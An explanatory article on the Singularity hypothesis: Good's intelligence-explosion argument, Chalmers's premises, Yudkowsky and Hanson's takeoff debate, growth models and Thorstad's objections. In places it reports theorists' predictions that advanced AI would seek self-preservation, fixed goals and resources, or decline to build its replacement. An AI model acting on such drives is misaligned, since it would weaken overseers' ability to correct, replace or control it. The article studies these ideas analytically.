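# The Singularity hypothesis and the claim that it is inevitable

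## What does the Singularity hypothesis claim?

The Singularity hypothesis is the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) beyond the human level would set off runaway technological growth and change society in ways that nobody can foresee. The idea goes back at least to the 1950s, and writers in fields far from computing now refer to it routinely. Matt Holman, Guy Walker and colleagues give a typical definition in a 2020 article in the journal *Ergonomics*, describing it as the hypothesis that superhuman AI "will set off a cascade of exponential technological growth" that irreversibly changes human civilisation. In a cascade, each advance makes the next one possible or faster.

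For that sentence, Holman and colleagues cite "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", a chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon in *Singularity Hypotheses*, which Eden, Moor and colleagues edited in 2012. The chapter uses "cascade" more narrowly. Muehlhauser and Salamon write that a large population of machines above the human level "may be able to create a rapid cascade of self-improvement cycles", in which AI systems improve AI systems. The ergonomics article applies the word to technology in general and changes "may" to "will". "Exponential" is also a poor fit, because Muehlhauser and Salamon list it among the things they decline to assume, along with the idea that AI progress will speed up rather than slow down.

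The ergonomics sentence is closer to Wikipedia's wording. In 2018, the article *Technological singularity* opened by defining the hypothesis as the claim that artificial superintelligence "will abruptly trigger runaway technological growth, resulting in unfathomable changes to human civilization". We can only guess whether Holman and colleagues had that sentence in mind, but the definition was familiar by 2020. It combines several claims.

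### Four claims, and a fifth

It packs in at least four claims, and each could be true while the others are false:

1. The trigger: people can build AI beyond the human level, and such AI is what starts the process.
2. The self-feeding series: once such AI exists, it improves AI, and each improvement makes the next one come sooner.
3. The spread: the gains carry over from AI into technology at large, such as medicine, energy, manufacturing and weapons.
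4. Unforeseeable change: society then changes in ways that nobody could have predicted beforehand.

AI might pass the human level and then improve at an unremarkable pace, without triggering a series in which each improvement helps produce the next. Or software might improve very quickly while laboratories, factories and regulators keep everything else changing at its usual pace. These possibilities also call for different evidence, since measurements of AI research can help show whether AI improvements feed further ones but provide little evidence about how fast anyone can build a power station.

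Writers on the subject drop the claim about foresight more often than any other, sometimes without saying so. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that by accelerating research, AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. It lists what to prepare for, including new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies, races to grab resources in space, and digital beings with moral claims of their own. Such a list is only useful if people can foresee a fair part of what is coming. Muehlhauser and Salamon, whom Holman and colleagues cite as their authority for the hypothesis, go further and predict that almost any advanced AI would try to preserve itself, keep its goals unchanged, improve its own intelligence and acquire resources.

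A fifth claim, which is not part of the definition, is that the Singularity is inevitable, meaning that it will happen whatever people decide. The other four claims describe what would follow if someone built AI beyond the human level, but leave open whether anyone will. A person can accept all four and still think that governments could prevent the Singularity by banning the development of such AI.

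Muehlhauser and Salamon, who are among the more careful advocates, think it misguided to be 90% confident that human-level AI will arrive this century, and equally wrong to be 90% confident that it will not. They think there is "a good chance" of an intelligence explosion after that point. Much of the end of their chapter is advice, chiefly to put work on AI safety ahead of work on AI capability, which makes sense only if decisions can affect the outcome. They also discuss AI researcher Ben Goertzel's proposal for a "Nanny AI", which would hold off a full Singularity while people worked out what kind they wanted. They would welcome the extra time, but doubt that a Nanny AI would be any easier to build than a safe superintelligence.

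They come closest to claiming inevitability when they compare an intelligence explosion to the evolution of eyes or the emergence of markets, which can come about by several paths and gather momentum once they begin. If the comparison is right, blocking one path will not be enough to prevent an explosion. That makes an explosion more likely, but not certain. The philosopher David Chalmers, who published the best-known formal version of the argument in 2010, is just as cautious. The *intelligence explosion* entry on GreaterWrong gives his premises and conclusion, each qualified by "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops the process, such as an effective ban.

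### Human level, superintelligence and self-improvement

To tell whether the trigger has occurred, we need a fixed meaning for "beyond the human level". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Muehlhauser and Salamon call it "AI" and require it to match or exceed human intelligence in virtually all domains of interest. In 2012 they contrasted it with Watson, the IBM computer that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but could not have done original science, even with a month's warning.

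They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in many different domains, relative to the resources used. This definition does not require consciousness. A chess program pursues its goal without being conscious, so the objection that machines cannot be conscious, even if true, does not count against the Singularity hypothesis.

Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. AGI is supposed to lead to superintelligence through what is usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Muehlhauser and Salamon point out that the "self" is a little misleading. An AI might edit its own code, but it might equally design a separate successor, or several AIs might work together on the next generation.

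Recent writers use "recursive self-improvement" even more loosely. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, also from Forethought, applies the term to every stage from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and includes cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. Recursive self-improvement in this sense can be well under way with no prospect of a runaway. "Intelligence explosion" is a narrower term for recursive self-improvement that keeps speeding up until AI is far beyond human ability.

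Explosions could also differ in how much of the economy they involve. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a version that needs only better AI software, one that also needs better chip technology, and one that needs both plus AI-driven improvements in chip production. The software version has the shortest delays, because training a new model takes less time than building a chip factory. It also involves the least technology outside AI, so it would establish that AIs can produce a series of better AIs but leave open whether rapid progress would spread to other technologies. Several technology executives announced in 2026 that the Singularity had begun, and how much they were claiming depends on which of these things they meant.

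### Exponential and runaway growth

People often use "exponential" to mean "explosive", and this is the worst error in the cascade sentence. A quantity grows exponentially when its increase is proportional to its size, which gives it a fixed doubling time. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten gives the example of a bank account. At 1% a year, the balance doubles in about 70 years and doubles again in the next 70. An economy that grows at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing capacity doubles every 18 months, held for roughly fifty years, and capacity grew some ten billion times. That growth was very fast, but it was still ordinary exponential growth, and nothing special happened at any point on the curve.

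Runaway growth is growth whose rate itself rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. The dividing line shows up in an equation from growth economics that Sandberg (2009) discusses in *An overview of models of technological singularity*:

X′(t) = g · X(t)^φ

Here X is the stock of knowledge, X′ is the speed at which it grows, g is a constant, and the exponent φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. When φ = 1, growth is exponential. When φ is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and when it is above 1, each takes less time than the last. The table gives the years needed for each doubling, assuming the first takes ten.

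| Doubling | Slowing (φ = 0) | Exponential (φ = 1) | Runaway (φ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Third | 40 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Fourth | 80 | 10 | 1.25 |
| Fifth | 160 | 10 | 0.6 |
| All five | 310 | 50 | 19.4 |

All three columns end at 32 times the starting level. In the runaway column, however, the doubling times add up to only 20 years even if there are infinitely many doublings. On paper, X therefore becomes infinite at year 20, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

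Sandberg lists infinite progress among the meanings of the term "singularity" but adds that few if any writers find it plausible, and Felten knows of no theoretical basis for expecting it. Some economists reject any model with φ above 1 because infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. Sandberg seems right to answer that a model can describe growth well for a while and then fail near the critical date because of something it left out. The Singularity hypothesis requires only that doubling times keep shrinking until AI is far past the human level, and the process may stop after that.

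Felten's other objection is that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially. In a comment under the post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered human population as a counterexample. Its growth rate rose from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%, cutting the doubling time from about 70,000 years to about 70. Christiano does not expect growth rates to rise indefinitely, and doubts that even the present rate can last. He asks instead whether the economy has room to reach growth of 10% or 100% a year, which most people would count as a singularity. By that standard, plain exponential growth is not a Singularity, and the world economy has grown roughly exponentially since 1950.

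A sudden arrival does not prove runaway growth either. Sandberg describes a simple model, based on a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which machine intelligence rises at a constant rate while human intelligence stays the same. Observers notice little while the machines are far below human level. When the machines cross the narrow range of human abilities, they appear to leap from dull to brilliant, although their progress has not accelerated.

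### Where the word came from

People were trying to predict when accelerating progress would end before computers existed. Eden and colleagues recount that the American historian Henry Adams proposed a law of acceleration in 1904, measured progress by coal consumption, and later calculated that history would reach its limit by about 2025.

The word "singularity" is traced to the mathematician John von Neumann through a tribute his colleague Stanislaw Ulam published in 1958. Ulam recalled a conversation about how the ever faster progress of technology seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. His description of the conversation does not mention thinking machines.

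The statistician I. J. Good described both the trigger and the self-feeding series in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The argument depends only on the machine's ability to design machines. A machine that beat people at designing AI but was mediocre at everything else would start the series just as well, so the trigger might come before AGI.

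Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from an ultraintelligent machine, but not that the machine itself was inevitable. He wrote only that it was more probable than not that one would be built in the twentieth century, and none was. He also wrote that such a machine is the last invention people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Quotations of this line often leave out the condition, as Sandberg's does.

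Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, applied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. In *Omni* magazine in 1983, he argued that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition like "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". His 1993 essay "The Coming Technological Singularity" made the term popular, and in it he wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge described other routes to the Singularity besides AI: large computer networks might "wake up", people might merge closely with their computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. Eden and colleagues still treat a singularity of enhanced humans as a separate scenario, very different from one that starts with AI.

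The term "singularity" makes more sense as a reference to black holes than to mathematics. At the centre of a black hole, quantities such as density stop making sense, and around the centre lies an event horizon, a boundary past which an outside observer can see nothing. Vinge made the inability to foresee what lies beyond the Singularity central to the idea.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the hypothesis in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which dated the Singularity to 2045 and described it as a "rupture in the fabric of human history". He bases his case on the long record of technological progress, which he sums up in a "law of accelerating returns".

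### Three schools that disagree

Yudkowsky (2007), irritated that these ideas were being mixed together, separated them into three schools in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Each school has a modest core claim and a strong one.

The school of accelerating change, whose main advocate is Kurzweil, holds that technological advances speed up later ones, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, which forecasters can use to predict when AI and other technologies will arrive.

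Vinge's event horizon school holds that every advance so far has come from human brains, and that the future will become different in kind once technology improves on those brains. In the strong version, that future is absolutely unpredictable. To know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, a person would have to play at its level, and to know what a superhuman mind would do, a person would have to be as intelligent as that mind.

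Good and Yudkowsky belong to the intelligence explosion school. Intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that, as in a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement sets off on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and progress then runs at the speed of transistors rather than neurons.

Yudkowsky holds that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. If change is accelerating, AI beyond the human level comes sooner, and if such AI improves itself, the world after it looks stranger. The contradictions appear in detailed forecasts, such as one that extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. On the strong event-horizon view, this forecast is impossible because it requires outguessing a mind greater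 than the forecaster's. On the strong explosion view, it underestimates the pace of progress because the trend records what human engineers achieved, and they would no longer be doing the work.

Two years later, Sandberg counted nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature and found that the main ones fall into much the same three groups. One of the other meanings is nearly the opposite of the popular idea, placing the singularity at the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve, when progress is fastest and begins to slow.

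The most important disagreement is over whether the Singularity needs a trigger. Kurzweil thinks it does not. In his law of accelerating returns, as Sandberg reports it, each method of doing something, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, gives exponential growth until its potential is exhausted, and then a new method takes over. On a graph, this is a chain of S-curves, each starting where the last one flattens. The chain goes back through the whole history of technology into biological evolution, and superhuman AI is one more product of a process that was already accelerating. For Good, the explosion starts only once an ultraintelligent machine exists, and his argument does not depend on whether progress before then is fast, slow or uneven.

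Evidence against one school can therefore leave another unaffected. The futurist Theodore Modis, a contributor to Eden and colleagues' volume, argues that technological change looks exponential only for a short stretch of an S-curve and then levels off. If Modis is right, Kurzweil's dates lose their support. Muehlhauser and Salamon's argument would be largely unaffected, since they set the trend curves aside at the start. It would be seriously weakened if improvements became harder to find faster than AI systems doing AI research became better at finding them. Growth through a chain of S-curves could still continue in that case, as long as new methods kept appearing.

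## How could one improvement in AI set off a runaway series?

The usual answer is that an AI good enough at designing AI could design a better one, which could then do the same. I. J. Good had this idea by the late 1950s. In Good's *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), the explosion begins as soon as people have a machine that can design a better machine. He expected people then to hand over every problem of science and technology, and thought the result might be Utopia or extermination. The well-known version comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Its steps are:

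1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, including the design of machines.
2. The machine can therefore design a better machine than people can. People designed the first machine, so anything better than people can design is also better than the first machine.
3. The same reasoning applies to the second machine, and to each one after it.

Good left part of step 2 implicit. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) states it explicitly and adds that the series appears only if every machine does what it is capable of.

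The steps leave open how much better each machine is than the last and how long each design takes. Being better than any one person also may not be enough, because large teams build modern AI systems, and a machine could outperform every engineer on a team but not the team as a whole. Running many copies of the machine might solve this problem, but Good does not mention copies in his argument.

*The Singularity: A Reply* (Chalmers, 2012) includes a parody of Good's argument by a teacher in the audience at a discussion in Berkeley. In the parody, a superteacher is a teacher whom we train to surpass every existing teacher. Since training teachers is one of the things teachers do, a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". Nobody seems to expect one. Perhaps we cannot train a superteacher at all, or a teacher who is 10% better does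 not produce pupils who are 10% better, or the limits of the human brain make each gain smaller than the last. AI may be different, since engineers can redesign an AI but not a pupil's brain. But somebody has to establish that difference with facts about AI, because the form of Good's argument does not establish it.

### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers divides the argument into premises so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which part is wrong. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. Absent defeaters:

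1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long. The timing is loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" within decades. The economist Robin Hanson objected that the conclusion was too weak to matter, because human intelligence is rising anyway and would reach that level eventually. IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade. Chalmers answered that this rate would add only 90 points in 300 years, far short of the gap between a mouse and a person.

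To support premise 1, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argues that if evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers should be able to produce it faster. He later gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role, partly because Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had pointed out a flaw in it. Even if evolution produces intelligence only by extraordinary luck, we would still find ourselves on a planet where it had happened.

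Premise 2 depends on how people build the first AI. If they use a method they can easily improve, they will soon have a better AI. Machine learning looks like such a method, because researchers can refine the learning algorithm or extend the training. Brain simulation on its own does not, since a more exact copy of a brain is no cleverer than the brain. Chalmers expects that simulated brains would help people find a method they could improve.

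The argument depends most on premise 3. Passing the human level takes one step, but getting from there to superintelligence takes a long series of steps, and something has to keep the series going. Chalmers assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He calls this the proportionality thesis and describes it as the most crucial assumption in the argument.

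Good's three steps can all hold whether the result is an explosion or a small improvement, so we can't tell from them which to expect. Suppose each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last. After 49 generations, the newest AI is more than 100 times as intelligent as the original designer, and Chalmers gives 100 times as an example of superintelligence. Now suppose each gain is half the one before, starting with 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%. Every machine still designs a better one, for ever, but none is more than about 21% more intelligent than the original designer.

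The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking gains reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that he had defined the series so that every step is at least a fixed size, so McDermott should instead attack the claim that each machine can take such a step. This is a fair point about logic, but it doesn't settle whether machines can take such steps. Chalmers expressed "mild disappointment" that none of the 26 commentaries on his article had focused on the proportionality thesis.

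Chalmers's own evidence for the thesis is modest. Small differences in ability between people seem to produce large differences in what they design. Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. This suggests that a little extra ability can achieve a lot when a field is new, but it doesn't show how much the same extra ability can achieve after designers have used up the easier ideas. Chalmers does point out that the thesis only has to hold for one type of AI that people can build, and for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

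Even if the thesis is true, runaway growth does not follow. If each generation is 10% better than the last and takes the same time to design, intelligence grows only exponentially. Chalmers adds that AI++ would follow quickly because AI+ would run on hardware much faster than the brain. Faster hardware would make the later steps quicker than the first, but it would not make each step quicker than the one before.

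These percentages all assume that intelligence can be measured on a scale. Chalmers shows that the argument doesn't need one. It needs a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, since better programmers can write programs that are even better at programming. That capacity must also correlate with other capacities that people care about. He thinks this correlation is more plausible for scientific ability than for happiness.

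### What counts as a defeater

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage. Others involve motivation. People might not want AI+ when it comes close, governments might ban it, or AI+ systems might decline to create their successors. Good had already worried that a selfish machine might not want to design its replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead.

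The definition is deliberately narrow. If "defeater" meant anything that could prevent a singularity, the conclusion would be only that there will be a singularity unless something prevents it. Under the narrow definition, diminishing returns to intelligence do not count as a defeater, but if they are severe enough, they make premise 3 false.

Chalmers thinks motivation is the most likely thing to stop the process, though he finds it far from obvious that anything will. He also considers the reply that a single AI+ with a strong desire to create greater AI+ would make the outcome inevitable. He accepts that this may be right if that system is the first AI+, but if others already exist, they may be able to control it. In either case, someone has to build the system first, so the reply does not show that a singularity will happen whatever people decide.

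### Cascades, cycles and insight

Each of Chalmers's generations repeats what the last one did, but the history of invention is less regular. Eliezer Yudkowsky had tried to describe this irregularity two years earlier in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), a post from his long debate with Hanson, which the two and their colleagues later collected in a book. The post describes three ways steady effort can produce a sudden jump.

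In a cascade, one development leads to a different one. Farming kept people in one place, which led to regular trade, then to records of debt, and then to writing. Farming also produced surpluses and cities, which let some people spend their lives on a single subject. Yudkowsky guesses that something similar separated human brains from chimpanzee brains, with natural selection working at its usual rate but coming across one useful change after another. He admits that predicting what will cascade is very difficult, and that human evolution is a sample of one.

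A cycle is a very regular cascade in which the output of a process becomes its input. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built from layers of graphite and uranium under a Chicago sports field in 1942. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, and some of these split further atoms. The average number of neutrons from each split that cause another is called k. If k is below 1, the reaction levels off, and if it is above 1, the reaction keeps growing. Fermi calculated that the pile would pass this point between layers 56 and 57. With 57 layers and the control rod far enough out, k reached 1.0006 and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes, whereas at 0.9994 it would have levelled off. Fermi let the reaction run for 28 minutes, so the intensity doubled 14 times and rose to about 16,000 times its starting level.

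An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes a wide range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. One insight often leads to another, but insights do not form cycles. For example, repeating Newton's work would not produce a calculus twice as powerful.

An AI that improves itself could involve all three. Yudkowsky expects jumps when AI systems become able to work on the theory of AI, because they could then have the insights themselves. He calls the comparison with the reactor inexact. It is weaker than it looks because improvements to software, unlike uranium atoms, are not interchangeable. A programmer cannot make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. A reader named Tyrrell also objected in the comments that Fermi had a model for predicting which layer would make the difference, while Yudkowsky had nothing comparable for AI. In addition, a reactor with a fixed doubling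 time grows only exponentially, so k = 1 is not the threshold for a runaway.

Hanson replied that progress comes from many small advances by many different groups. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarizes his view. The AI revolution would resemble the agricultural and industrial revolutions, in which various people improved various technologies over decades or centuries. Later technologies built on earlier ones, as the steam engine did on gears and the railway did on the steam engine. If no single advance matters very much, and groups can copy or buy each other's discoveries, no one machine or laboratory is likely to get far ahead of the rest.

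Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about where the improvement happens. Hanson accepts that change could be fast. He argued that superhuman AI might cause the economy to double every month or even every week, according to *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012). Many groups building on one another's work could still produce a runaway series. Hanson's reply counts against Yudkowsky's view that one AI could improve itself in isolation until it overtakes the world.

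The record since 2008 partly supports both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through a hundred small changes rather than a few big ones, much as Hanson would expect. Both models use the transformer, a fairly simple design that made many problems easier, which fits Yudkowsky's idea of an insight. However, Google researchers invented and published it, and their competitors built on it, so even a large insight may spread too quickly to give its owner a lasting lead.

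### Faster machines and cleverer machines

A series of machines could also become faster without becoming more intelligent. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and traces the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who made it in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and human-level AI systems take over that research. The first doubling takes two years. These systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, by which point speed has doubled infinitely many times.

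In an intelligence explosion, each machine is a better designer than the last. This could happen without a speed explosion, and a speed explosion could happen without it. A speed explosion might produce an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person but has only ideas that a person could have had, given time. An intelligence explosion might produce ever better designers that each take a decade to finish their work. The two are most powerful together. In Chalmers's example, a machine spends two years of its own time designing a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and the successor does the same.

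The four-year calculation includes only the thinking needed to develop a chip. It leaves out physical steps that faster thinking does not shorten, such as waiting for the concrete of a chip factory to set. This is one reason recent arguments concentrate on software.

Hutter doubts that speed amounts to intelligence. If an AI and its surroundings speed up equally, the AI cannot notice any difference. If only the AI speeds up, it can think longer about each decision, which helps until it has made full use of the information available. Noughts and crosses has a perfect strategy that is easy to learn, so extra speed cannot improve a player who knows it. Hutter finds an intelligence explosion implausible if computing power is fixed, even with better algorithms.

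Chalmers answers that enough speed would have much the same effect as greater intelligence. He imagines a being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project did with hundreds of geniuses over five years. This seems right for the Singularity hypothesis wherever the speed of thought limits progress, because the hypothesis is about what happens to technology and society. Hutter's point matters more where researchers need new information. For example, however long a being thinks about a drug, it won't know whether the drug works until somebody tests it.

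### A model of the series

Yudkowsky suggested standing well back from a self-improving AI and asking for its average multiplication factor. Readers of his post pointed him to endogenous growth theory, the branch of economics that studies where new ideas and productivity come from. Its equations offer a way to ask his question without counting discoveries. A simple version for AI software is:

(dA/dt)/A = c · E^λ · A^(−β)

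Here A is the software level, meaning how much useful AI work a given set of chips can do. The left-hand side is A's growth rate as a proportion of its present level. E is research effort, and c is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well extra effort turns into extra progress. If λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If λ = 0.5, doubling the effort multiplies the growth rate by only about 1.4, because researchers duplicate one another's work or have to wait for results. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same effort produces.

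While people do the research, E depends on how many researchers a company can hire. Now suppose AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. Putting A in place of E gives:

growth rate ∝ A^(λ−β)

Better software therefore adds researchers but also leaves them with harder problems. If λ is larger than β, the added researchers outweigh the added difficulty, and the growth rate rises with every improvement. If β is larger, the growth rate falls. If the two are equal, the software grows exponentially.

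The ratio r = λ/β expresses the same condition in one number. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research effort put into it. Growth runs away only if r is above 1. Researchers disagree about its value and about whether it stays constant as the software improves.

The table gives the length of each doubling in months, with λ = 1 and a first doubling of 12 months.

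| Doubling | β = 0.7 (r = 1.43) | β = 1 (r = 1) | β = 1.3 (r = 0.77) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 9.7 | 12 | 14.8 |
| Third | 7.9 | 12 | 18.2 |
| Fourth | 6.4 | 12 | 22.4 |
| Fifth | 5.2 | 12 | 27.6 |
| All five | 41 | 60 | 95 |

With β = 0.7, each doubling takes 2^(−0.3), or about 0.81, times as long as the last. With β = 1.3, each takes about 1.23 times as long. In the slowing case, the software still becomes 32 times as efficient in about eight years, so a great deal of progress is possible even if r is below 1.

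Setting λ = 1 is generous, because it assumes that a thousand AI researchers make a thousand times as much progress as one. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.7, r is 0.86 and growth slows. Someone confident that improvements do not get harder very quickly could still doubt a runaway if they think large numbers of researchers get in one another's way.

Near the threshold, the two outcomes look almost identical for a long time. Growth eventually runs away with β = 0.99 but not with β = 1.01, yet five doublings take about 59 months in the first case and 61 in the second. Fermi could see within minutes that his reactor had gone critical. People watching AI software improve might need many years of data to tell whether growth would run away, unless r was well above or below 1.

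The model also describes a series of improvements in software efficiency, which is different from intelligence. David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* holds that any version of the hypothesis must specify which quantity is supposed to accelerate, and he focuses on the general intelligence of AI systems. A thousandfold rise in A could mean running a thousand times as many AI researchers without making any of them more capable. Developers could, and probably would, also use the gains to train more capable systems. But the equation does not describe how capability rises with efficiency, so a further argument is needed to show that runaway growth in A would lead to superintelligence.

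### Why the equation reaches infinity

With β = 0.7, the doubling times have a finite sum, as they did in the earlier example with φ = 2:

12 / (1 − 0.812) ≈ 64 months

Taken literally, the calculation implies that the software becomes infinitely efficient a little over five years after the start. This result comes from assuming that λ and β stay constant however good the software gets. Ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold gain, would take 56 months, and twenty, roughly a millionfold, would take 63. All later doublings would happen in the final month, with the fortieth taking less than three hours.

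Long before then, the pace would depend on something else, such as the time needed to run an experiment or the minimum computation a task requires. Every task requires some computation, so A has a ceiling on fixed hardware, even if nobody knows where it is. Chalmers argues that physics also sets limits, because relativity, quantum mechanics or a finite supply of energy would rule out infinite speed and intelligence. He adds that human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near those limits.

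Hutter gives an example of an infinity that comes entirely from the choice of scale. Suppose the best possible chess program scores 1, and actual programs improve towards it, scoring 0.9, then 0.99, then 0.999. If we instead measure the same programs by 1/(1 − score), the results are 10, 100 and 1,000, and they go to infinity as the programs approach perfect play. Before taking a rising curve as evidence of an explosion, we need to know that its units correspond to something we care about.

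The convergence date is also too sensitive to serve as a forecast. Changing β from 0.7 to 0.9 moves it from 64 months away to about 179 months, or roughly 15 years, and a β of 0.99 moves it to about 145 years. If r falls below 1 and stays there, there is no convergence date. If that happened after ten doublings, the software would be about a thousand times as efficient as when AI took over the research less than five years earlier, but further improvements would come more and more slowly.

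## Do returns to AI research stay high enough for a runaway?

AI software can run away only if r stays above 1 through many doublings. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, makes the main case for doubting that it will in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, and he disputes only the growth assumptions. He argues that advocates of the hypothesis make an extraordinary claim about growth without evidence to match, though he does not try to prove such growth impossible.

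Some versions of the claim are extraordinary. In a model from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad warns that such curves often flatten. For example, world population grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a famous model from 1960 implied an infinite population by 2026. But in 2019, the United Nations projected a population of about 11 billion in 2100.

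This is a good reason to start from a low probability, but it is not evidence about AI in particular. Thorstad's other four reasons are more specific: good ideas become harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, physics and money limit hardware, and extra computing power adds less intelligence than one might expect.

### Harder problems and more researchers

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the first fish are shallow and easy to catch, but the rest are deeper and harder to catch, so each one takes longer. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, compared with less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

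In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found that research productivity, the growth a field achieves per unit of research effort, was falling across a range of industries, products and firms. Thorstad reports that they found an eighteen-fold fall in semiconductors between 1971 and 2014, or a halving about every ten years. Chips kept improving at the pace of Moore's law only because the industry put far more people and money into research.

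Thorstad expects AI systems that do research to face the same problem, since the easier discoveries run out no matter who makes them. He adds that even a small decline in returns becomes very large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

But if AI does the research, research effort compounds too. In the earlier model with λ = 1 and β = 0.7, research productivity has fallen 128-fold after ten doublings of software efficiency. However, the same chips now run 1,024 times as many AI researchers, so the software improves eight times as fast as it did at the start.

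Semiconductors, which economists treat as a prime example of falling research productivity, still had a high r. At one doubling every two years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or about four doublings. Dividing 21 by 4 gives an r of roughly 5. People did the research, and doubling chip capacity did not double the number of researchers, so no runaway followed. AI software may well have a much lower r, but we cannot conclude that it does just because improvements are getting harder to find.

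Commenters on Riley Harris's Effective Altruism Forum summary of Thorstad's paper had a similar argument. One pointed out that standard growth models assume strong diminishing returns and still predict runaway growth if AI can do most economically useful tasks and economic output can pay for more AI workers. A defender of the paper replied that it treats diminishing returns as one reason to demand a strong argument, not as decisive. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) adds that progress can speed up in calendar time even while each improvement takes more work. Writing, printing and digital networks all helped make this possible by letting more people work in parallel and reuse what others had found.

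### Does intelligence keep up with computing power?

The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If machine intelligence had risen in proportion, computers in 2022 would have been 33 million times as intelligent as in 1972, which Thorstad thinks many readers will find implausible. He also cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and underground oil reservoir modelling.

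Whether an improvement is linear depends on the scale, though. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) points out that exponential growth in intelligence is linear on a logarithmic scale. Walsh raises this as a difficulty for the Singularity hypothesis, but it is equally a difficulty for Thorstad's evidence, because chess ratings use a logarithmic scale. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 means about a hundred to one. A program that gains 400 points every decade therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent.

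A runaway depends on how much a better system adds to AI research. A system that doubles the research effort has the same effect whether we score it as 10% more intelligent or ten times as intelligent.

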